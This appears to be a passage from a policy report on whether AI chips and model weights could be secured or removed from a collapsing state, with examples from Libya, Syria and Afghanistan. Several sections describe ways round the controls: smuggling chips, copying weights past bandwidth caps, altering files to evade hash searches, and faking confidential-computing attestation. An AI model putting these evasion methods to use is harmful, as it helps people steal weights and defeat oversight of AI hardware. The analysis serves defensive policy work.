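Crews with less time could take the most valuable parts and leave the rest. The chips in an NVL72 sit in 18 trays, four to a tray, and technicians can slide the trays out of the rack. The Americans did much the same in Libya when they took the missiles' guidance systems first. A crew with only a few hours could smash the chips.

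Evacuating chips gets much less practical as data centres grow. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 would fill 487 racks and take 14 flights to move. A one-gigawatt data centre could power roughly half a million Blackwell chips, in about 7,000 racks. Moving those would take almost 200 flights, and ten crews would need more than seven months to pack them. Outsiders would need far more people, or would have to disable most of the chips on site instead.

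The owner would probably want the chips back. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000, so 10,000 would have cost $300 million to $400 million. Unlike Kazakhstan's uranium, evacuated chips could be used again straight away. A foreign company could install them in almost any data centre with enough power and liquid cooling. Their value would also make them attractive to a government short of cash, or to a militia that had just captured them.

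### Small clusters and smuggled chips

A government could also spread its chips across many buildings. A typical eight-chip server from the generation before Blackwell uses up to 10 kilowatts and weighs about 130 kilograms, light enough for four people to carry to a van. Ten thousand chips would fill 1,250 of these servers. If the government put a dozen or so servers in each of 100 barracks, ministries and universities, none of those buildings would stand out on a satellite image.

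Export records would help find chips that a government had bought legally, but smuggled chips would be missing from the records or listed as being in another country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, writes that members of Congress wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to explain reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. China has been the main target of American chip controls for years. A failing government would have less money and fewer front companies than Chinese buyers, but it might need only a few dozen servers.

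Outsiders might therefore remove the large data centre and miss the smaller systems that the army was using, much as inspectors in Syria removed the declared chemicals and missed the bombs. Removing the data centre would still be worthwhile if it stopped the government from training new models or running thousands of copies of one at once, but it would do little to stop the government from running a model that needed only a single server.

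### Tracking chips

Nvidia already sells chips that can report where they are. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets a customer prove the identity and location of its chips to American auditors. So far it covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold.

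According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system tracks chips using data from the servers and the delay in their communications. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that comes back after two milliseconds must have come from within about 200 kilometres, since the signal had to travel there and back. If a chip meant for Abu Dhabi was in Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometres away, its reply could not reach a server in Abu Dhabi in less than about 60 milliseconds. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Abu Dhabi to answer for it.

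Location checks work fairly well against smuggling but less well in a collapsing state. A militia that captured a data centre intact would pass the check, because the chips would not have moved. The government could also disconnect the site from the internet, which would stop the checks. That would usefully warn outsiders but would not affect the chips. Nvidia's new requirement covers neoclouds, so it would not apply to a government that runs its own data centre.

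The US Congress is considering a broader requirement. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make exporters use some mechanism to detect whether anyone has diverted their advanced chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose between several methods, including location checks and periodic inspections.

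Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that a company could hide smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection. The objection is reasonable, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. In a collapsing state, however, there might be no inspections.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later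 makes Foster's account more believable.

The bill was not yet law in early December. Its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed a group of chip measures for inclusion.

Even if the bill passes, it will not let anyone turn off a chip. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) says the original version required location checks but no kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, stresses that a chip would keep working normally even if someone moved it. This makes the checks easier for buyers to accept, but it also means the checks could not stop a failing government from using its chips.

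### Locking chips

A hardware licence would make that possible. No law requires one, and Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches.

The manufacturer would build a secret key into each chip. When a chip's licence was about to run out, the chip would send a random number to the licence issuer. The issuer would send back a signed message containing the same number and a new allowance, perhaps 30 days or a fixed amount of computing. The chip would check the signature and carry on. If no valid message arrived, it would slow down or stop. The random number would prevent the holder from reusing an old message, and an allowance measured in computing would make it pointless to tamper with the chip's clock.

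A shorter licence would give better protection but cause more accidental shutdowns. If a militia seized the data centre at a random point in a 30-day licence, it could use the chips for 15 days on average. A one-day licence would reduce this to about 12 hours, but a damaged internet cable could then stop every chip in the building within a day, including any that a hospital relied on.

The coded locks on nuclear weapons work on a similar principle, but chips would be easier to practise on than warheads, because anyone who wants to break the lock can buy spare chips and take them apart in a laboratory. A casing that erases the key when someone opens it would make this harder. If each chip has its own key, a stolen key would unlock only one chip, but a flaw in the software that checks the licence would probably let an attacker unlock every chip of that model.

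Estimates suggest that Ukraine, which had missile factories and nuclear physicists, would have needed 6 to 18 months to get around Moscow's launch codes. A militia, or a government whose engineers have fled, would probably take longer and might not survive long enough to finish. A lock that a stable state could break in a year might therefore be enough to stop a failing one, unless a capable foreign ally could break the lock somewhere safe and send the solution.

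Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches a gift to hackers. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key might be able to stop or unlock all of a country's chips. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. It also notes that its products are used in hospital scanners and air traffic radar.

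The danger of a stolen key is real, even though Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose anything that could put off foreign buyers. Splitting the key between several countries would reduce that danger, but they would then have to agree quickly in an emergency. The worry about hospital scanners seems easier to answer, because a law could limit the licences to chips for large data centres. Much of Nvidia's argument is also about secret controls that users have not agreed to, whereas buyers would know about a hardware licence from the start.

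It would be harder to reassure buyers that nobody would abuse the lock. A government that could turn off another country's chips during a coup could also do so during a trade dispute. Even a rumour of such a feature can cause trouble, as in 2025, when China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting over claims that its chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as speaking of "serious security issues".

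Buyers who distrust American locks might choose Chinese chips. The governments most worried about losing power would have the strongest reason to switch, so the locks might mostly end up in countries that never need them. This would matter less if the best unlocked chips were much slower or hard to get, or if China wanted similar locks on its own exports.

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Effect if a faction seized the data centre |
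|---|---|---|
| US export licence | In force, with wide exemptions in the UAE | Could stop new deliveries |
| Nvidia's location software | In use; Nvidia is making it compulsory for foreign neoclouds | Would show that the chips had not moved, or would stop reporting |
| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Similar to Nvidia's software, for more buyers |
| Hardware licence | Proposed | Would stop or slow the chips once it expired |

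### A reported shut-off for chip factories

The world's most advanced chipmaking machines may already have a remote shut-off. According to Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, ASML and TSMC have ways to disable them if China invades Taiwan. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is ASML's largest customer for the machines.

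The Bloomberg report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two said American officials had talked to the Netherlands and Taiwan about the danger of an attack. Two others said ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and no invasion has tested the arrangement.

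The report is plausible because ASML already services these machines regularly and supplies their parts. Even without a shut-off, an invader that captured a TSMC factory would have trouble running it for long without ASML's help. The shut-off would mainly deny the invader the first weeks or months of production, and might also reduce the incentive to seize the factory.

If the report is accurate, TSMC accepted the arrangement in peacetime, for use against a foreign invader. A government might accept a similar lock on its data centres if the lock protected it from rebels or a neighbour and it had a say in when to use it. It would be less willing to accept a lock that foreigners could use against the government itself, which outsiders would need if the rulers became dangerous. The shut-off would also not affect chips that had already left the factory.

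### The drone strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, the same day. RUSI calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, the shared data centres where companies and governments rent computing power.

The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the drones damaged buildings and cut off power, and that fire suppression systems caused water damage. Firefighters then shut down the electricity and the generators. Amazon's UAE region has three groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep their services running if one group fails. The attack hit two of the three and disrupted about 60 cloud services.

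Banks, payment systems and consumer apps stopped working properly, according to RUSI. Amazon advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions. Some customers could do this easily, but a bank required to keep its records inside the country might not be allowed to.

RUSI thinks that Iran very likely hit the UAE sites on purpose. It suggests that Iran wanted to scare off investors, disrupt daily life and perhaps learn whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings. Iran is very unlikely to have known this already, because cloud companies do not publish customer lists and customers' work can move between buildings without outsiders noticing.

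An outside power trying to disarm a failing government would have the same problem. It might bomb a data centre after the government had moved its targeting system to another building, or to a cloud company abroad. The more a government shares its computing with civilians, the harder that computing is to attack lawfully. Under the laws of war, a building with military and civilian uses can be a legitimate target. But the attacker must distinguish military from civilian objects, and the expected military gain must justify the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that this harm includes lost data and failures in other services, even if nobody dies in the building.

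The strikes suggest that large data centres are physically fragile. A few drones, followed by water and a power cut, put two of them out of action. Outsiders who only wanted to stop a dangerous system for a few days might just need to cut the building's power. If they wanted to keep the chips from whoever took over, they would have to remove the racks or destroy them one by one, since chips in an undamaged part of the building would probably still work.

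### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of such attacks to deter any state from trying to dominate the others with advanced AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage any such project, and they call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally to air strikes. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that fewer civilians would be in danger.

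Critics doubt that a threat to sabotage AI projects would be as clear as the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is obvious, but rivals might disagree about how advanced an AI project was and when it had become dangerous enough to sabotage. They also might not know where all the chips were. A state that expected sabotage could bury its data centres or spread the work across many sites. Attacking a nuclear power's data centre could also start a much larger war.

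The proposal is about powerful states in a race and seems less suited to failing ones. Training a leading model takes months in a large data centre, which gives rivals time to notice and interfere. A failing government would more likely run a model that someone else had trained, perhaps on a few servers. A ruler who expects rebels to overthrow him next week may also care little about a threat to his data centre, although the engineers and officers around him might take it more seriously.

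Sabotage would be less risky against such a government, because it is unlikely to have nuclear weapons or many allies. But this would be ordinary forced denial, with the problems that Israel and the United States had in Iran.

### What would fail without an attack

Power would probably be the first serious problem for a large data centre in a collapsing state. Ten thousand Blackwell chips need about 20 megawatts, including cooling. Generating that much power from diesel would take roughly 130,000 litres of fuel a day, or about four large tanker trucks. A besieged government might prefer to use the fuel for its tanks and hospitals. If the cooling stopped, the chips would overheat and shut down within minutes.

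Outsiders could therefore disable a large site by blocking its fuel, and could reverse this later. They would need to cut the site's supply without cutting everyone else's, which is difficult if both come from the same power station or port. An eight-chip server would be harder to disable this way because it could run on about 65 litres of diesel a day, which almost any army could find.

The chips themselves would last much longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. Even if every such fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9 percent of its chips in a year at that rate. These faults seriously disrupt training, where one failure can stop thousands of chips working together. They matter much less for running a finished model, since the other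 servers can continue.

A lack of staff could do more damage. Data centres need people to repair pumps, replace power supplies and restart software, and many of those people could find work abroad. Foreign companies might also evacuate their employees and stop sending parts. The remaining technicians could keep some racks running with parts taken from others, so the site would probably decline over months instead of stopping at once. That could be too slow to prevent an ousted government or a militia from using the chips, since they might need them for only a few weeks.

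### Chips and the first four conditions

| Condition | Large data centre | Small clusters and smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can find and count it | Mostly; the building is easy to find, and sales records help with the chips | Poorly |
| Hard to copy or replace | Yes, for a country under export controls | Partly; a few servers are easier to smuggle |
| A custodian who consents and has control | Depends on who owns and runs the site, and who holds the roads | Unlikely |
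| Somewhere safe to go | Yes; other data centres could use the chips | Yes, once found |

AI chips are harder to replace than the table's comparison with weapons might suggest. Very few companies can make advanced ones, and a failing government could not build its own chip factory the way Iran built enrichment plants, so it would have to buy or smuggle replacements. If outsiders removed 10,000 chips and kept export controls tight, they might therefore delay the government's training of its own models by years. The delay would be much shorter if another supplier was willing to sell.

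Getting consent to remove AI chips would be more complicated than it was for weapons in Libya or Syria, where one ruler could order the sites opened. An American cloud company might agree to remove its chips while the host government refused because its tax office and police relied on them. The company could turn the chips off from abroad without the government's permission, but that would cut off its own customers, and an angry government could seize the building and the chips.

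The best time to agree on a plan is when the data centre is built. The owner, the host government and the exporting country could decide who may order a shutdown, who pays for the aircraft and which services must keep running. The UAE has good reason to discuss such a plan after the attacks of March 2026, and doing so would not imply that its government is about to fall. A government already losing a war would be more likely to see the proposal as a sign that its allies had given up on it.

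## Could model weights, and access to models, be taken back?

A company that runs an AI model in its own data centre can close a foreign government's account within minutes. Taking back the weights is much harder, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. Weights that are already public cannot be taken back. The nearest precedent is Afghanistan in 2021, where the Taliban captured devices containing fingerprints and iris scans. They may not have got into one central database, because the Americans had cut off access a week earlier.

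### Copying a model and proving it gone

The one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model contains 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment for a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second, so it could send the whole model abroad in about 13 minutes. By comparison, removing Syria's declared chemicals from the country took 167 days, from the first convoy to the last.

Each convoy also reduced Syria's stock of chemicals. But a government could hand over a model's weights and still have them, because sending them abroad only transfers a copy.

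The file's size helps defenders somewhat. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes copying as trivial for anyone with "unthrottled access", which suggests limiting transfer speeds. A model's answers are mostly text and need little bandwidth, so the operator can cap the traffic leaving the building. At 10 megabits a second, the same file would take more than nine days to send, and someone might notice. The AI company Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had started using such limits. But a cap doesn't stop a technician from copying the file to a portable drive, and a militia that controls the building can remove the cap.

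Checking for leftover copies is harder still. Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft by comparing the uranium that went into a plant with what came out. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who watched staff wipe every drive in a data centre still wouldn't know whether an engineer had a copy at home. Searching other computers for the file would not help much. Investigators usually look for a known file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, and changing a single weight changes the code. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would also halve the file's size, often with little loss of quality, so a search by size could miss it too.

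Access logs might record the copying, unless the person who did it also controlled the logs. Even complete logs would miss copying on machines without logging.

Outsiders might still want a government to delete its weights before rebels arrive. If the government has only one copy and really deletes it, the rebels get nothing. But outsiders would have to take its word for both, as they did with Syria's declaration. Wasil, Smith and colleagues warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that if a powerful model's weights leaked or were stolen, the American government's ability to respond could be seriously weakened. They want the weights protected before companies develop such models.

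### When the model runs abroad

If a government uses a company's model over the internet, the company can cut off access by canceling the government's passwords or blocking its internet addresses, without sending anyone into the country.

Companies have withdrawn access to their models for political and legal reasons. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China, where it had never officially offered its services, that it would block their access from 9 July. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, quickly offered replacements, and some customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The block was therefore only a nuisance for most developers, and it probably helped OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

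In late September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used, but it continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Microsoft had investigated after the *Guardian* and its partners reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. But the *Guardian* also reported that the unit had apparently moved its recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article.

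Microsoft showed that a provider can withdraw particular services from one part of a government. A company could, for example, stop an army from using a model to choose targets while still letting hospitals use it to plan deliveries. A provider should also act before it announces anything. The cut-off came seven weeks after the article, and Unit 8200 needed only days to move thousands of times as much data as a large model contains.

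A government could prepare to lose access to a model by saving its answers and training a smaller model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to build its R1 model. But distillation takes chips and skilled engineers, and a failing government would be short of both. The government could more easily open a new account through a front company in another country, or switch to an open-weight model.

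Cutting off access to models may have the least effect on the most dangerous uses. A drone unit whose enemy is jamming its communications cannot rely on a data centre abroad, so it has a strong reason to run its model locally. Civilian departments such as a tax office do not have this reason, so closing every account a government holds might hurt them more than its army.

### The American rule on rented chips

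A government can also rent chips abroad and run its own model on them, and the data centre's owner may know very little about what the model is doing. For years, American export controls did not prevent this, because they covered shipping a chip but not giving someone remote access to it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, reaffirmed in 2014.

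Chinese AI companies used the gap to rent Nvidia chips overseas legally. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that an American agency was mapping how they did this, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. A new rule took effect on 19 November, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

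Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran, Libya and Sudan, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

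"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. The threshold is about 758 H100s, or roughly 300 of the newer Blackwell chips. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across linked buildings.

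The rule could make it harder for a government under embargo to train a large model on rented chips, but it would do much less to stop that government from running one. An eight-chip server accounts for about 1 percent of the threshold, so a customer could rent more than 90 of them without triggering the licence requirement.

The timing would also be a problem in a crisis. Data centres that already provided this much compute to the companies concerned have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. By comparison, Assad's government fell less than two weeks after the rebels began their final offensive. A data centre that ignores the deadline can "face future export restrictions", which could stop it from getting new chips but would not turn off the ones it has.

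It is unclear whether the rule covers governments. Morrison Foerster describes the customers as companies, but Wiley's alert also uses the broader word "entity". A ministry or militia that rented chips in its own name might fall outside the rule, although other American sanctions could still apply. A country that is stable today might also not be on the embargo list when its government starts to fail.

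The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about the customer. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, enough power for about 750,000 Blackwell chips. If that many physical chips can get past the controls, a front company with a cloud account can probably get past them too.

For American AI companies that sell access to their own models, the change may be small. BIS has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export, as long as the foreigner cannot download it. Wiley's lawyers think the new rule narrows this position but does not entirely reverse it.

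The same rule removed an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS had created that control in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, but announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, so the removal changed little in practice. Still, the United States has now tightened its control over remote use of chips while dropping a control on the weights that could run on them.

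### Closed weights inside the country

A developer may keep its weights private but still install a copy in a foreign data centre, perhaps because the host government wants its citizens' data to stay in the country. The developer then has to protect that copy in a building it might lose control of.

Weights are easy to encrypt on a disk, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them, and someone who controls the machine could read them then. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by doing the work inside a protected part of the chip. Jang explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the chip can prove to a distant computer what hardware and software are in use. It signs the proof with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.

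A developer could use this to keep control of the weights from abroad. It would send the encrypted weights to the data centre but keep the decryption key in another country. Each time a server started, its chips would send their proof to the developer's computer, which would check it and send back the key in a form that only those chips could read. The chips would then decrypt the weights internally and output only the model's answers.

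If a militia took the building, the developer would stop sending decryption keys. The militia could still use the model until the server restarted, because the decrypted weights would stay in the chips' memory while they had power. After a restart, the militia would have a terabyte of encrypted data it couldn't read. Power cuts, which are common in collapsing states, would help the developer by forcing a restart.

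A hardware licence would disable the chip, whereas this method protects only one developer's model. The militia could erase the encrypted file and load an open-weight model onto the same chips.

The standard reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2024. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The right-hand column below is an attempt to apply the levels to a collapsing state, which RAND did not do.

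| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who that might be in a collapsing state |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A curious looter |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A hacker who hopes to sell the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | An engineer leaving the country with a drive |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | A foreign intelligence service helping one side |
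| SL5 | Those powers' highest-priority operations | The same service, with far more people and time |

RAND recommends security levels SL4 or SL5 for the most advanced models. Jang lists three of RAND's requirements for confidential computing at SL4. The protected part of the chip must resist physical attacks, it must run only approved code that never outputs the weights, and the encryption key must never leave it. The last requirement guards against someone stealing the key from the developer. In a collapsing state, though, a key that the developer can refuse to send again may be more useful than one that stays in a captured chip.

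Physical attacks are the main weakness in this setting, because whoever captures the building can open the servers and take as long as they like. According to Jang, RAND noted that Nvidia's H100 did not provide the necessary protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that a device costing less than $1,000, connected to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that also support confidential computing. With those keys, they could fake the proof that a server with Nvidia chips was secure, and a developer who relied on that proof might send the decryption key to an attacker. A developer that knew it had lost the building would refuse to send the key, so the attack would be most useful to a host government that secretly prepared before anyone else noticed trouble.

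Developers have taken up many of RAND's ideas. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for protecting weights while a model is in use. It assumes that the attacker already controls every machine connected with the system, which is roughly the situation after a coup. But Jang found that only Nvidia's chips appeared to have this protection built in, and that Google's and Amazon's own AI chips lacked it. A developer that uses several kinds of chip would need to keep its most sensitive weights off the less secure ones.

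RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that nobody could extract its weights. An attacker at the highest level might have more than 1,000 people, including hackers, people who recruit human agents, and specialists who can learn about a model from a building's electricity use. Few militias could do any of this, but a foreign ally might do it for them.

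People can also fail under pressure that security plans do not anticipate. Nevo points out that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the weights, so a developer can restrict access to a small group. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive tasks. This guards against one dishonest employee, but it is less useful if armed men are holding both employees, or if both have decided to leave the country together. Relying on people abroad to release the key would be safer than relying on either employee.

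None of this helps outsiders control a model that the government owns. A government that has trained or adapted its own model will hold the keys itself, and one worried about foreign interference may refuse to buy a model unless it gets the keys.

### Weights that anyone can download

By December 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only some months behind the leading closed ones. A government that lost access to an American model could therefore switch to an open-weight one that would have been among the world's best fairly recently. Even if open-weight developers stopped publishing new models, they could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

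Most governments could obtain the hardware to run a large model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, just enough for a trillion-weight model such as Kimi-K2.5 at one byte per weight. At four bits per weight, the model would need about half as much. The larger version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop might have.

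These requirements tend to fall over time. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a model running on one expensive gaming chip could match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that pattern continues, a limit on compute will have to cover smaller and smaller machines to block the same abilities.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think developers will probably keep releasing highly capable models unless governments intervene. They argue that such models would greatly increase the danger from malicious groups, for example by helping them make biological weapons. Others value open-weight models because users don't depend on a foreign company that might cut them off, and a stable democracy could reasonably want that protection too.

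A failing government with an older model may still be at a disadvantage, because its neighbours could use newer models to find and repair weaknesses in their networks before the government attacks. But this only works if the neighbours make the repairs, and newer models abroad would not protect villages within range of the government's drones.

### What the Taliban inherited

American forces in Afghanistan used handheld scanners known as HIIDE to record the fingerprints, irises and faces of suspected insurgents and of Afghans who worked for the Americans. In August 2021, The Intercept reported, citing a military official and three former military personnel, that the Taliban had seized some of these devices during their final offensive. The National Security Archive (2021) noted that nobody had established how many devices the Taliban had or how much of the central American database was exposed.

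Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* cites two American officers who said that each scanner could store at least several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person worked for. Newer models relied more on the internet but still kept local copies of profiles for people on American projects in the area.

The organisation examined six systems that foreign governments or institutions had funded or helped to build. The table shows their status as of spring 2022.

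| System | People it covered | Did the Taliban get the data? |
|---|---|---|
| American military biometric database | At least 2.5 million people, including suspects and staff on American projects | Some of it, from captured scanners |
| National identity cards | Afghans who had registered | Probably, since ministry offices could open the records |
| Afghan biometric database | Soldiers and police | Unknown |
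| Army and police payroll | Soldiers and police, with details of their relatives | Disputed |
| Intelligence service payroll | Intelligence staff | One former official said so, without confirmation |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families | The judges interviewed were convinced of it |

A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban held him for 12 days in November 2021 and scanned his eyes and fingers with a HIIDE device. They said they would kill him if it showed he had been in the military. It found no match, and they released him. Judges described an arrest at a passport office in Bamiyan, where fingerprints reportedly helped the Taliban identify another judge. One judge fled before the Taliban came to her house, and they then went to her mother's. She believed only the court's payroll system had her mother's address.

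The commander's account is the best evidence that the Taliban used captured equipment, because he recognised the device from his training. It does not show that data on the device led to anyone's death. The report about the judge in Bamiyan came second-hand through a messaging group, and the Taliban could have learned the mother's address from neighbours. But the Taliban had a strong motive to use the data, and journalists had already reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters used biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces on buses, then killed them.

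The main dispute is over whether the Taliban had access to the army and police payroll system. An unnamed former official told a journalist that they did. A former government adviser gave Human Rights Watch a different account, based on conversations with ministry technology officers and a senior employee of the company that ran the system. The adviser said these people had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the American government had removed the servers from the country. Neither the United States nor the company gave a substantive answer when asked.

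If the adviser was right, the payroll system shows that removal can work for digital records when only the central copy matters and somebody acts before the capital falls. The handheld scanners were harder to secure because each one carried its own data. Likewise, an AI model that soldiers reach through a central server would be easier to secure than one they carry on laptops.

The Taliban also needed people who knew how the systems worked. They reportedly detained two senior employees of one company to make it keep maintaining a system, but the company refused. A former special operations official told The Intercept that the Taliban lacked the equipment to process the scanners' data, but that Pakistan's intelligence service might help them. A captured AI system could also depend on its engineers, so evacuating them might keep a militia from using it even if the weights stayed behind. But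 if the model were open-weight, its many users abroad could help the militia instead.

Some Afghans had protected themselves by giving false information. A former deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the judges hid their profession. They had thought for years that the Taliban might get the records. The foreign governments that paid for the systems have not explained what precautions they took.

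### Weights and the first five conditions

| Condition | Model that runs abroad | Closed weights inside the country | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can find and count it | Mostly; the provider knows the account but perhaps not the real user | Only the copies the developer knows about | No |
| Hard to copy or replace | The weights yes, the service no | Only while the encryption holds | No |
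| A custodian who consents and has control | Yes, the provider | Partly; the developer may hold the key but lose the building | No |
| Somewhere safe to go | Yes; the weights are already abroad | Yes, but removing one copy may leave others | No; moving a copy achieves nothing |
| Inspectors can check for remnants | Partly; the customer may have kept the model's answers | No | No |

A model that runs abroad is in some ways easier to take away than a chemical weapon, because only the provider has to agree, but the customer can replace it with another model. If closed weights are inside the country, the outcome depends on what the developer prepared before the crisis. Published weights meet none of the conditions for being taken back.

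Limiting compute can make up for some of this, since a model is useless without chips to run it. Suppose an eight-chip server runs a trillion-weight model and produces 2,000 tokens a second in total (a token is a word or part of one). If the model needs 50 tokens a second for each automated hacker it controls, the server can run 40 hackers at once. A data centre with 10,000 similar chips could run 50,000 hackers. Removing the data centre would greatly hinder a government that planned to attack thousands of networks at once.

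It would matter much less to the police tracking insurgents' phones. At 2,000 tokens a second, the one server would produce about 173 million tokens a day, enough for nearly 350,000 short assessments of call records if each takes 500 tokens. Choosing targets for a few dozen drones would need even less computing.

Barnett and Scher treat controlling chips and securing weights as the main ways to restrict dangerous AI, and leave open what other methods exist. If a failing government already has an open-weight model, outsiders can control only the chips, and they would have to find every suitable server in the country to stop the government from using the model at all.

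## Who would have the authority, money and staff to do it for AI?

No organisation has the job of securing AI chips or models when a government collapses. Cloud companies have technicians who could pack up a data centre, and the United States can refuse to export more chips. But no treaty specifies who may order a shutdown, and no fund exists to pay for one. The closest published proposals deal with other problems, mainly the training of very powerful models and the spread of chips to hostile groups.

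### What the weapons inspectors had

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, its stockpile became illegal, and the OPCW already had inspectors who knew how to check it. The nuclear system is larger, with the IAEA monitoring more than 700 declared facilities using over 1,400 surveillance cameras, about 400 sensors and more than 23,000 seals. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group.

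McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that governments needed about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force. The treaty also helped create a stigma against governments that consider operating outside it. McNamara doubts that AI could easily acquire a similar stigma, because people use it throughout society and can copy much of it cheaply.

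| | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Legal for civilian use, under inspection | Banned | Legal, with some export controls |
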